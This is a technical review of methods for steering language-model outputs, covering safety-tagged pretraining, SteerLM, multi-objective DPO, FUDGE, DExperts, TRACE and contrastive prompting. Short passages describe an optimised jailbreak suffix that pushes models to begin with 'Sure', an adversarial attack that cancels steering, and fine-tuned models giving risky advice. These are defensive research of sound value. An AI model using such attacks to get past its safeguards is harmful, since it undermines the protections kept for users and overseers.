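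General ability hardly changed. Across nine standard tests, the model trained on raw data averaged 42.8%, and the one trained on rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9%. The score on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but both models were very poor at it. On 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, the safety-pretrained model gave more helpful answers than the ordinary one, but the paper's introduction mentions a modest rise in unnecessary refusals.

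### When to introduce the tag

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the start of pretraining. Several of the same researchers then tested whether that was the best time to introduce it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewritten texts, refusals and tagged passages from the start, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. The second and third saw only safe text until then. A fourth saw only safe text throughout.

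The best starting point depended on how the operator would use the model:

| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% to 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that the search works best when tagging starts early because the model has more time to learn which texts go with the tag. To support this, they cite a simple classifier that they trained to separate safe from unsafe text using only the last layer's state. It was most accurate for the model that had seen tags from the start. For ordinary decoding, they guess, without testing it, that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, and that very early safety training may teach it shallow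 rules.

The last row is an exception to the advantage of starting early. In this test, a program tried many meaningless endings for a harmful request and kept those that made the model most likely to begin its answer with "Sure". With the search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the model that had tags from the start. The researchers call this result surprising, and it matters in practice because anyone with the model's weights can run this attack.

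Models with an earlier start also saw more safety data in total, so the study doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But if only quantity mattered, a start at 0% would have given the best results everywhere. Some of the gap between ordinary decoding and the search could also come from beam search itself rather than the tag. Ordinary decoding drew each token at random from the ten most likely, while the search followed ten versions of the text and always gave the same answer.

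Starting early did little harm. The models that started early had about the same general ability or slightly better. With ordinary decoding, they were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With the search, they refused slightly more of these requests, but their answers were more often helpful. Sam and colleagues also counted how often the model produced the warning tag itself, because a program could stop there and show a standard refusal.

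### What the tag's probability measures

The model learns how the labeller would tag a passage, not whether the passage is harmful. In Korbak's models, the probability of a bad tag at the start of a sentence estimates how likely Detoxify was to score that sentence above the cutoff. Since 95% of sentences scored above it, the bad tag should have a high probability even in a harmless document.

For the warning tag, the number also depends on how often the tag appears in unsafe text:

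P(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(the labeller flags this passage | text so far)

The probability should be only about 0.05 even when a passage is certain to be flagged. The 0.030 for "idiot" in the example therefore means a 60% chance that the labeller would flag the passage, and the 0.002 for "friend" means a 4% chance. Some of these flags would be false alarms, because a model that imitates the labeller well also copies its mistakes.

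The tag's probability can also fall as a text continues without tags, even if the wording is no safer. In unsafe training text, about one token in twenty was a tag, so the chance of seeing 60 tokens in a row without one was 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Suppose the words of an answer are equally typical of safe and unsafe text. After 60 tokens without a tag, a model that had learned the training data perfectly would assign about a 4% chance that the passage was unsafe, down from 50%, and the tag's probability would fall from 0.025 to about 0.002. Real models only approximate this, and the effect should matter little to Safe Beam Search, which compares candidates of the same length. But an alarm with a fixed threshold could become less sensitive as an answer gets longer.

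The red flag token that Xhonneux and colleagues added by fine-tuning shouldn't have this problem. Their model learned to predict the token only from text that didn't already contain one, so a long stretch without it isn't evidence of safety. This may be why their signal held up in long conversations. Their training also pushes the token's probability towards 1 in harmful text, rather than towards 0.05, so a reading of 0.03 means different things in the two systems.

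### Keeping the tag out of the user's reach

A model without tags has to work out from the text what kind of document it is writing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, source) × P(source | text)

where the sum runs over the two sources. Whoever writes the text controls the last factor, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit are enough to shift it. If the operator states the source, that factor disappears. This is the case for conditional training in general, but Korbak's good tag is only one token in the same stream as the user's words, and later words can outweigh it.

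Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the labels a separate input. In their 3-billion-weight model, a second network takes a list of features, such as topics or styles, that the next stretch of text should have or avoid. The main network can read this second network's output but can't change it, so nothing a user types directly alters the instructions. The researchers used 844 features instead of Korbak's two tags, and took them from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. If the operator specifies no features, the model predicts them itself.

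To test the separate input, the researchers trained another model to write additions to the user's request that would cancel the steering without spoiling the answer. This attack cancelled the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in the new model, compared with 11 of 33 in an ordinary model of similar size that was fine-tuned to follow a list of the same features in its prompt. The ordinary model's weaker result may also be due to its having learned the features only in fine-tuning. An attacker who could write directly into the new model's internal layers removed most of the steering.

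These models are all small by the standards of 2026. O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Korbak, tried a learned tag on models of 30 to 550 billion weights in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They wanted to fine-tune a model on data that mixed useful habits with bad advice without making the model worse in general. First they trained it on invented documents in which AIs behaved badly only when a special "quarantine" token was present. Then they fine-tuned it on the bad advice with that token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

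In the 120-billion-weight model, this reduced the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21% and of other misconduct from 41% to 17%, compared with a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but had never seen the documents. The method did not work reliably at 30 or 550 billion weights. Even at 120 billion, prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour when the token was absent. O'Brien and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with an ordinary written instruction to give harmful advice, in place of the documents and the token. This led to a lower rate of risky advice and about the same rate of other misconduct.

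## Training the model to accept requested attribute levels

Tagging training text as good or bad provides only two settings. If the developer labels the text with numerical attribute scores instead, a user can ask for an answer with helpfulness 4 and humour 0. The model has learned from examples what answers with those scores look like, so it can write one without a separate scorer running during generation.

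### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described an early model of this kind from the software company Salesforce. It had 1.63 billion weights, and every sequence in its training text began with a control code that named the source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. For a code *c*, the model learns

P(text | *c*) = P(token 1 | *c*) × P(token 2 | token 1, *c*) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, *c*) × …

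so the code can affect every token, including the first. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene of terror after the Horror code and praise for a kitchen tool after the Reviews code. A further code after Reviews set the star rating.

These codes needed no extra labelling, because websites already record where a text came from and how many stars a customer gave. Few texts come with scores for helpfulness or humor, so a developer who wants to control those attributes has to add the scores.

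### How SteerLM works

Dong and colleagues did this at the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2023. They started with Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations with human ratings for each answer. They kept the ratings for quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness, and converted each one to a whole number from 0 to 9. The method has four steps:

1. Train an attribute predictor. A language model reads a question and an answer and learns to write the ratings as a line of text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
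2. Label the data. The predictor rates the 48,800 Open Assistant conversations again, along with 348,600 from an Anthropic dataset that had no such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the labelled answers. Each example has the question first, then the line of ratings, then the answer, and the model trains only on predicting the answer.
4. Have this model write several new answers to each training question, always requesting quality 9. The predictor rates these answers, and the model trains on them with the ratings they actually got.

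Poor answers stay in the training data, as they do in conditional training, because their low scores mark them as poor. The last step also trains the model on answers that miss the requested level. If a request for humour 9 produces an answer that the predictor rates 4, the answer becomes a training example for humour 4.

To test general quality, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0, and had GPT-4 score the answers to 80 varied questions. The largest SteerLM model, with 43 billion weights, scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total. Rankings by 12 human volunteers implied that it would beat ChatGPT-3.5 59% of the time, though the margins of error overlapped. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT-3.5's 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

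Fine-tuning on the Open Assistant answers without ratings gave a score of 79.7%. Adding the human ratings raised it to 96.2%, and replacing those with the predictor's ratings produced most of the remaining gain. The final round, on the model's own answers, added half a point. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) left that round out of a later version, described in *HelpSteer*, because it added so little.

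The ratings clearly help a model tell good answers from poor ones. But this test included no requests for intermediate attribute levels, so it can't show whether the model would have produced them.

### Changing one level at a time

Dong and colleagues tested this for toxicity. They took the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into very inappropriate answers, gave them to the model at four toxicity settings, and scored the replies with Perspective.

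| Requested toxicity | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The score rose at every step, but more than half of the rise came between 0 and 3. The model was trained on a different scale from Perspective's, so there was little reason to expect a linear rise. Still, the top setting raised the average by only 0.04.

Only two examples cover humour. When the prompt was "Tell me a joke", the model told one at humour 9 but falsely replied "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or below. Its response changed more gradually when the question was how to spend a day. It listed activities at low settings, added a cheeky remark at 6, and replied "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

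Wang and colleagues tested two other attributes, verbosity and complexity, on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its training data included about 37,000 new answers that raters had scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from U.S. grade 8.5 to 9.1.

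Length may be easier to control than attributes such as humour, because a program can count tokens exactly, whereas a predictor of humour will always make some mistakes. *L1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly while meeting a length stated in the prompt. Users could trade accuracy against length smoothly by changing the requested length.

### One request for the whole answer

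A model like SteerLM estimates P(token | text so far, attribute) without the multiplication in the steering formula. The requested levels stay in its input, so they can influence every token, and the operator needs to run only one model.

A model trained this way has no separate estimate of how well its answer matches the requested levels as it writes. If a joke slips into the first paragraph of an answer that should have humour 0, no score drops to push the second paragraph back towards seriousness. The method also has no γ, so if the model responds too weakly to humour 0, the user can't request a lower number. An operator could run the attribute predictor on the finished answer and try again after a miss, but that is filtering, which brings back the need for a second model.

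The model is also weak at handling unusual combinations of levels. Seven attributes with ten levels each make ten million combinations, and SteerLM's training data had fewer than 400,000 conversations. The final round of training doesn't add new combinations, because it requests only those that occur in the data. For any other combination, the model has to put together what it learned separately about each level.

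Models can sometimes follow combinations of attributes they weren't trained on. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a politics forum with an opening in French, a pairing they hadn't found in the training data, and got a sensible continuation. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this ability using reviews labelled for attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. They held some combinations back from training and measured how accurately the output matched the requested attributes.

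| Combinations held back | Control codes, seen | Control codes, unseen | FUDGE, seen | FUDGE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78.9% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 42.1% |
| Half | 77.8% | 70.0% | 57.2% | 41.5% |
| As many as possible | 77.9% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 40.9% |

Control codes lost more accuracy as the gaps in the training data grew. FUDGE did worse throughout, so scoring every token doesn't solve the problem. A scorer also learns from lopsided data, so if most of the negative reviews in its training data are about hotels, it may treat hotel words as negative.

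Better training can help, but how much depends on the test. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) proposed a method for dialogue that lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on emotion when the combination of attributes was new, compared with 3.9 for control codes. When Zhong and colleagues tested the same method with half the combinations held back, its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 67.7%, a larger drop than control codes had. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022), a model trained on commands in ordinary English had little trouble with new pairings of topic and length, though the task was probably easier because those two attributes have little to do with each other.

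### Why correlated attributes are hard to separate

Suppose a training set has 100 answers. Forty-five are long and helpful, 45 are short and unhelpful, five are long and unhelpful, and five are short and helpful. The correlation between length and helpfulness is 0.8. A user who wants a short, helpful answer is requesting a combination the model has seen only five times. Worse, a model that ignored the length score and wrote more whenever the helpfulness score was high would get the length right in 90 of the 100 examples, so training does little to teach the model to control length separately from helpfulness.

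In practice, the link between helpfulness and verbosity can be much weaker. Their correlation was 0.26 among the answers that Wang and colleagues collected, and 0.06 in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset with a better spread of short and long answers. Developers can therefore weaken an accidental correlation by collecting the kinds of answer that are missing.

Other correlations follow from what the words mean. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second, and more data won't change that much, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. porby's request for cheerful nonsense about dolphins was coherent because an answer can be nice but wrong, whereas a request for "helpfulness 4, correctness 0" is close to a contradiction. Wang and colleagues found that their other four ratings accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness, so once a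 user has set those four, setting helpfulness as well adds little.

### Weights instead of levels

A user can also state how much each quality matters compared with the others. The developer represents this as weights that add up to 1, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. (These are not the weights inside the model.) In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind to follow such weights. Their method, MO-ODPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. "Online" means that the model writes the pairs during training.

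For each training question, the program draws a set of weights at random and writes them in front of the question. The model then writes two answers. A separate reward model for each objective scores both answers without seeing the weights. The program multiplies each score by its weight and adds them up, and DPO trains the model towards the answer with the higher total. With invented scores, the arithmetic looks like this:

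| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The detailed answer scores higher with the first weights and the cautious one with the second, so the same pair can train the model toward opposite preferences. For this pair, the preferred answer changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.55, and a weight of 0.6 produces the same preference as a weight of 1. The model can learn to respond gradually to the weights only from many pairs that switch at different points.

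Gupta and colleagues tested the method on chatbot questions, where helpfulness competed with harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts, where overall quality competed with factual accuracy. They ran each trained model at 11 settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other, and plotted the average reward for one against the average reward for the other. A good method gives a curve that lies far out on both axes, with its points well spread. They compared four alternatives, with similar amounts of computing:

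- Rewarded Soups trains one specialist model per objective by reinforcement learning, then blends the specialists' internal weights in the requested proportions.
- ODPO Soups does the same with specialists trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL writes the requested weights in the prompt, like MO-ODPO, but trains by reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context writes target scores in the prompt and trains on labelled answers, which makes it the closest to SteerLM.

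MO-ODPO's curve lay beyond all of these except ODPO Soups, and its points were evenly spaced. ODPO Soups reached the highest reward on each individual objective but gave worse trade-offs between them, because each specialist model scored poorly on the objective it hadn't trained for. Since a model can learn to exploit the reward models it trains against, Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the answers, and it rated MO-ODPO's above those of every baseline.

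The results depended on how the program drew the weights. On the chatbot questions, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that made nearly the same compromise whatever the request. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found the same sensitivity in *Which Preferences to Train On?* and had the program keep shifting towards the weights the model was currently handling worst. Their method matched or beat the three fixed ways of drawing weights that they tried, but they didn't compare it with MO-ODPO.

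### Whether requests are met in proportion

Setting an attribute's weight to 0.5 doesn't necessarily produce half as much of that attribute. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their model listed some animals. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

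He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tried to make the response more proportional by adding a training penalty when the rewards strayed too far from the requested weights. They checked whether the results came out in the same order as the requests, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is perfect. Their model scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives they tested, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context and 1.00 and 0.96 for Rewarded Soups. The model also worked with weights it hadn't trained on, though these all lay between weights it had trained on.

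The rank correlation can be 1 even when the steps between results are very uneven, as it would be if requests for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 produced results of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. These figures also come from averages over many prompts, and a single answer can be far from the requested level. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

The choice of scorer also affects the results. When Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers with reward models not used in training, their own method stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context's scores collapsed, apparently because it had learned to score well on particular reward models. *MATO* (2026) found that trained methods gave smoother, better-spread curves than putting the weights in an ordinary model's prompt, but lower rewards overall.

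### What else moves

Asking a model to change one attribute often changes others. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that asking a model for expertise made its answers less efficient. The model added caveats, alternatives and checks that were each reasonable but together made the answer harder to use. That study used prompts, but a fine-tuned model could learn the same association if the expert answers in its training data were long.

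*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured such side effects separately from failures to make the requested change. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no more formal. If the rewrite is 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, it has missed a quarter of the requested change, so its miscalibration is 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The side-effect score is the unwanted movement divided by the total, 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. For Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model following written requests covering four attributes, the median side-effect score was 0.72.

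They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to change either reading difficulty or formality while leaving the other alone. The averages were:

| Version | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Trained to reduce both errors | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 1.46 | 0.03 |

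Training made the model much better at delivering the requested change but didn't reduce side effects. The untrained model's low side-effect score is partly misleading, because the model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which can't have side effects.

Hard-to-read texts are usually formal, so Chang and colleagues also compared requests that followed this correlation, such as harder and more formal, with requests that went against it, such as harder and less formal. Before training, side effects averaged 0.22 for the first kind and 0.33 for the second. After training, both averaged about 0.32. Chang and colleagues count this almost closed gap as progress in separating the two attributes, but it closed mainly because side effects increased for requests that followed the correlation.

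## Steering an unchanged model with a separate scorer or a contrasting prompt

A developer who can't retrain the main model can still steer it during decoding, provided the program can read its next-token probabilities. The attribute score can come from a second, usually smaller, model that has learned the attribute from labelled text. It can also come from running the main model twice at every step, once with an instruction such as "be polite" and once without. The difference between the two sets of probabilities shows which tokens the instruction makes more likely, and the program can exaggerate that difference.

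### Scorers that run beside the model

FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by the score that a small classifier gives it, which is the steering formula with γ = 1. The classifier has to read every candidate separately, so for each token written, Yang and Klein scored only the 200 candidates that the main model ranked highest. Even with a shortlist of ten, FUDGE took over six times as long as Director. However, the classifier is easy to reuse. It works with any main model that splits text into the same tokens, and a developer can combine several classifiers by adding the logarithms of their scores. The verse system used three, for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

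GeDi avoids reading the candidates one by one. Its scorer is a small language model trained with control codes, like CTRL, and it reads the text twice, after the code for the wanted attribute and after the code for its opposite. Each reading gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both attributes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into a score:

score = P(text and token | wanted) / [P(text and token | wanted) + P(text and token | unwanted)]

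The comparison removes whatever the two codes have in common. A scorer trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability after either code, so the word gets no advantage when GeDi steers a model writing about something else. Krause and colleagues found that the same scorer tended to turn every prompt into a film review when it wrote the text itself. GeDi needs two extra passes through the scorer for each token. With a scorer about a quarter the size of the main model, the time per token rose from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

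Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the two codes with two separate models. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), and multiplied the main model's probabilities by the ratio between them:

new probability ∝ P(token | text so far) × [P(token | text so far, expert) / P(token | text so far, anti-expert)]^γ

By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds that a comment is non-toxic by this ratio. If the anti-expert gives "idiot" five times the probability that the expert does, writing "idiot" divides those odds by five.

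Liu and colleagues used γ = 2. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations with GPT-2 Large and recorded the highest Perspective score. These worst scores averaged 0.527 for plain GPT-2 and 0.314 with steering. The expert alone averaged 0.485, so most of the improvement came from the contrast. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. But generating each token requires running three models, and *DExperts* reports that generation took two to three times as long as with the plain model.

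### How TRACE calculates the possible futures

All three scorers learn from examples to guess how an unfinished text will turn out. TRACE, which Weng and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, calculates this instead. In their example, the text so far is "It's a pain", and the language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. "In" usually leads to "the ass" or "the butt", so only 10% of its continuations count as non-toxic, against 80% for "to". Multiplying each word's probability by its non-toxic share gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the more likely choice even though "in" is itself harmless.

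The exact calculation is infeasible for a real language model, so TRACE calculates the futures under a much simpler imitation of it, called a hidden Markov model. This model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a next state, with a probability that depends only on the current state, and then produces a token, with a probability that depends only on the new state. For the toxicity test, Weng and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Large. On one graphics processor, writing the texts took about 18 hours and fitting the model took two hours. A developer has to do this only once for each language model, whatever attributes they want to control later.

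The attribute comes from a very simple classifier, which gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. Because both models are so simple, the program can work backwards from the end of the text. With no tokens left to write, every state has a value of 1. For each earlier step,

value of a state = Σ P(next state) × average token weight in the next state × value of the next state

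where the sum runs over all the next states. Suppose there are only two states, friendly and hostile, with average token weights of 0.99 and 0.80, and the model stays in the same state nine times out of ten. With one token left, the friendly state is worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.97, and the hostile state 0.82. With two left, the values are 0.93 and 0.69. The program can calculate them all before it sees a prompt.

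During writing, the method only has to estimate which state each candidate leads to. For example, "colleague" might lead to the friendly state with a probability of 0.9 and "idiot" with a probability of 0.3. With two tokens left, the expected score for the rest of the text is 0.91 after "colleague" and 0.76 after "idiot". If the words' own weights are 1 and 0.5, multiplying by them gives final scores of 0.91 and 0.38. This takes little time compared with running the language model. The reported overhead was 10% in the first preprint and is 20% in the published version.

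### How much TRACE reduces toxicity

Weng and colleagues repeated the 25-continuation test, with these results for GPT-2 Large:

| Version | Average worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| TRACE, unmodified scores | 0.353 | 19.6% | 25.4 |
| TRACE, scores stretched in training | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| TRACE, scores stretched in training and decoding | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
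| Retrained with DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |

The second row, the version closest to plain Bayes' rule, hardly helps. Nearly all of the improvement comes from stretching the scores. Before fitting the token weights, Weng and colleagues converted each text's non-toxicity score to a logit, multiplied it by 10 and added 3. This turns a score of 0.5 into 0.95 and a score of 0.2 into about 0.00002. The classifier learns from these exaggerated scores to give toxic words very low weights. The calculated score is stretched again during decoding by an amount the operator can adjust, which serves the same purpose as γ.

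The steered model beat the DPO version, and its continuations were slightly more varied than the plain model's by the entropy measure on which the DPO version did badly. However, the classifier was trained on scores from Perspective, which also scored the results. A check on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead. On a five-point scale for non-toxicity, the plain model got 4.39, the DPO version 4.65 and TRACE 4.69. TRACE still improved on the plain model, but its lead over DPO was negligible.

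Weng and colleagues also list results for DExperts, GeDi and other older methods, all of which TRACE beats by a wide margin. They copied the older methods' figures from earlier papers, and Perspective has changed since. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of prompts rated toxic in a standard set fell from 21,744 to 11,676 when the set was scored again after more than two years. This probably explains why plain GPT-2 scores 0.527 in Liu and colleagues' table and 0.385 in TRACE's. Relative to its own baseline, DExperts lowered the score by 40% and TRACE by 58%. TRACE may well be better, but measuring by how much would require scoring both sets of texts on the same day.

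### Seventy-six characters from one model

Adding an attribute requires only a new list of token weights. Weng and colleagues fitted lists for 76 characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor, from about 300 questions and answers each. Fitting each list took about three seconds. The "76 personalised models" in the paper's abstract are one unchanged language model with 76 lists of weights.

For most of the characters, GPT-2 Large steered with TRACE scored higher on role quality than the same model prompted to play the part. But the classifier that steered the text also measured its role quality, which gave TRACE a large built-in advantage. The comparison also favored TRACE because GPT-2 isn't trained to follow instructions. The sample answers, from Gemma 2B, suggest that the method captures a character's vocabulary better than it plays the character. For example, when asked to define freedom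 as Thor, the steered model wrote about Loki in the third person.

Lists of weights are also easy to combine. Multiplying the weights for non-toxic text by those for political text lowered the average worst toxicity from 0.386 to 0.190 and raised the average political score from 0.169 to 0.344. Each change was about as large as when Weng and colleagues controlled that attribute alone.

### What token weights and hidden states leave out

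The classifier gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, so "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" get the same score. It also can't account for sarcasm, quotation, or words that are rude in one dialect and ordinary in another. Weng and colleagues compared how well this classifier and a neural network could reproduce Perspective's scores. The classifier's prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.386 and the network's was 0.007.

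No weight exceeds 1, so a text's score also can't rise as the text gets longer. For example, if an insult in the first sentence lowers the score, an apology in the last sentence can't raise it again.

The hidden Markov model takes some context into account, because it can learn that one kind of word tends to follow another. But its only record of the text so far is its estimate of the current state, which can't capture who said what three paragraphs ago. It would therefore be poor at predicting contradiction, or helpfulness, which depends on the user's question. The language model still chooses each word based on the full text, and only the forecast of how each choice will turn out is crude. That forecast seems to be good enough for controlling toxicity.

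### Why a second prompt acts as a scorer

Contrasting prompts need no labels and no second model. The program runs the language model on the text with an instruction and again without it, then adds λ times the difference:

log score = log P(token | instruction, text) + λ × [log P(token | instruction, text) − log P(token | text)]

A softmax turns the results into probabilities. With λ = 0 this is ordinary prompting, and with λ = −1 the instruction has no effect.

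The bracket contains an attribute score, although nobody trained one. By Bayes' rule,

P(token | instruction, text) / P(token | text) = P(instruction | text, token) / P(instruction | text)

The last denominator is the same for every candidate. The ratio therefore ranks tokens by how strongly each one suggests that the writer was following the instruction. Putting this back into the first formula gives

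new probability ∝ P(token | text) × P(instruction | text, token)^(1 + λ)

which is the steering formula with γ = 1 + λ. The instruction takes the place of the attribute. Like a trained score, this one looks ahead to some extent, because a model with an instruction to be polite also favours words that lead to polite sentences. But developers train chatbots to obey instructions, not to estimate which instruction lies behind a text, so nothing in the training checks whether the implied score is any good.

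Here is one step for "Sam from accounts is a real", with invented probabilities and the instruction "be polite":

| Candidate | No instruction (λ = −1) | Instruction (λ = 0) | Ratio | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| colleague | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| friend | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

For λ = 1, the program multiplies the instructed probabilities by the ratios, which gives 0.18, 0.53 and 0.45, and divides each by their total of 1.16. For λ = 2, it multiplies by the ratios once more before rescaling. The instruction alone leaves "idiot" at 0.30, and each unit of λ roughly halves that probability. At λ = 3, "friend" overtakes "colleague" because the model associates "friend" slightly more with politeness, so an operator who only wanted to avoid insults also gets a warmer message.

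### Results from exaggerating a prompt

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, tested the idea on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. In one task the model had to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, and in another it had to do the reverse. The instruction was the same with and without the contrast, so the comparison isolates the effect of exaggerating it:

| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
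|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Instruction only (λ = 0) | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Instruction exaggerated (λ = 1) | 63.1% | 62.4% |

The exaggerated instruction succeeded about twice as often as the plain one and beat a trained classifier. Perplexity rose from about 52 with the instruction alone to about 68.

Contrast can also steer a model away from a prompt. Telling OPT not to write toxic text made its continuations of very toxic prompts worse, raising average toxicity from 0.375 to 0.441. OPT isn't trained to follow instructions, and mentioning an unwanted subject can make a model write about it. Pei and colleagues instead described the text as toxic and set λ to −2, which pushes as far away from the description as ordinary prompting would push towards it. Toxicity fell to 0.299, compared with 0.355 for FUDGE. Human raters judged 43.8% of the steered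 continuations toxic, down from 56.0%, but also judged slightly fewer fluent.

Subtracting a whole prompt also changes the probabilities of many words unrelated to toxicity. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) treats models, prompts and classifiers as terms that a developer can add and subtract with weights. One of its operations, called a union, lets the developer penalise only the tokens that become more likely under the toxic prompt and leave the proportions among the others unchanged. This made it possible to apply a much stronger penalty. The method divides by the sum of the weights, so subtracting a union with a weight of 0.96 amounts to an exponent of 24. A token that the toxic prompt makes only 10% more likely drops to about a tenth of its former probability, before rescaling.

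They tested this on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the web forum 4chan. With Llama 2 13B, average toxicity was 0.288 for the plain model, 0.208 for Pei and colleagues' method and 0.201 for the union. Adding a small contribution from a trained classifier lowered average toxicity to 0.172, so the two kinds of scorer seem to detect partly different things. But when GPT-4 compared replies for toxicity and relevance, it chose the two methods about equally often, preferring the union in 40% of cases and Pei and colleagues' method in 38%.

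*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) used the contrast for personalisation. The instruction was a fact about the user, such as "I enjoy comedy movies", and the request was to describe a film that didn't fit it. Llama 2 7B Chat answered with λ set from −1 to 3. Fifteen people, who didn't know the settings, each rated how personalised 70 answers were. Ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67).

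The participants rated personalisation, not accuracy. With ordinary prompting, the model's response to a comedy fan included a warning that *Blade Runner 2049*, a grim science fiction film, wasn't a laugh-out-loud comedy. At λ = 3, the response praised the androids' humour and described a villain's campy delivery as comic relief. Accuracy on general science questions fell by only about 4.6% at that setting, so steering this strongly probably distorts opinion and emphasis more than plain facts.

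### Setting the strength for each question

A fixed λ exaggerates the instruction even when the model would have followed it well without help. *SDA*, which Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, describe, sets it separately for every question:

1. The model answers the question, and GPT-4.1 scores the answer from 0 to 100.
2. A formula turns the score *S* into an amplifying factor *a* = 2 / (1 + *e*^(1 − 100/*S*)) − 1. A perfect score gives 0, a score of 80 gives 0.12 and a score of 25 gives 0.91.
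3. The model answers again with contrasting prompts, at λ = *k* × *a*, where *k* is a whole number that the developer chooses.
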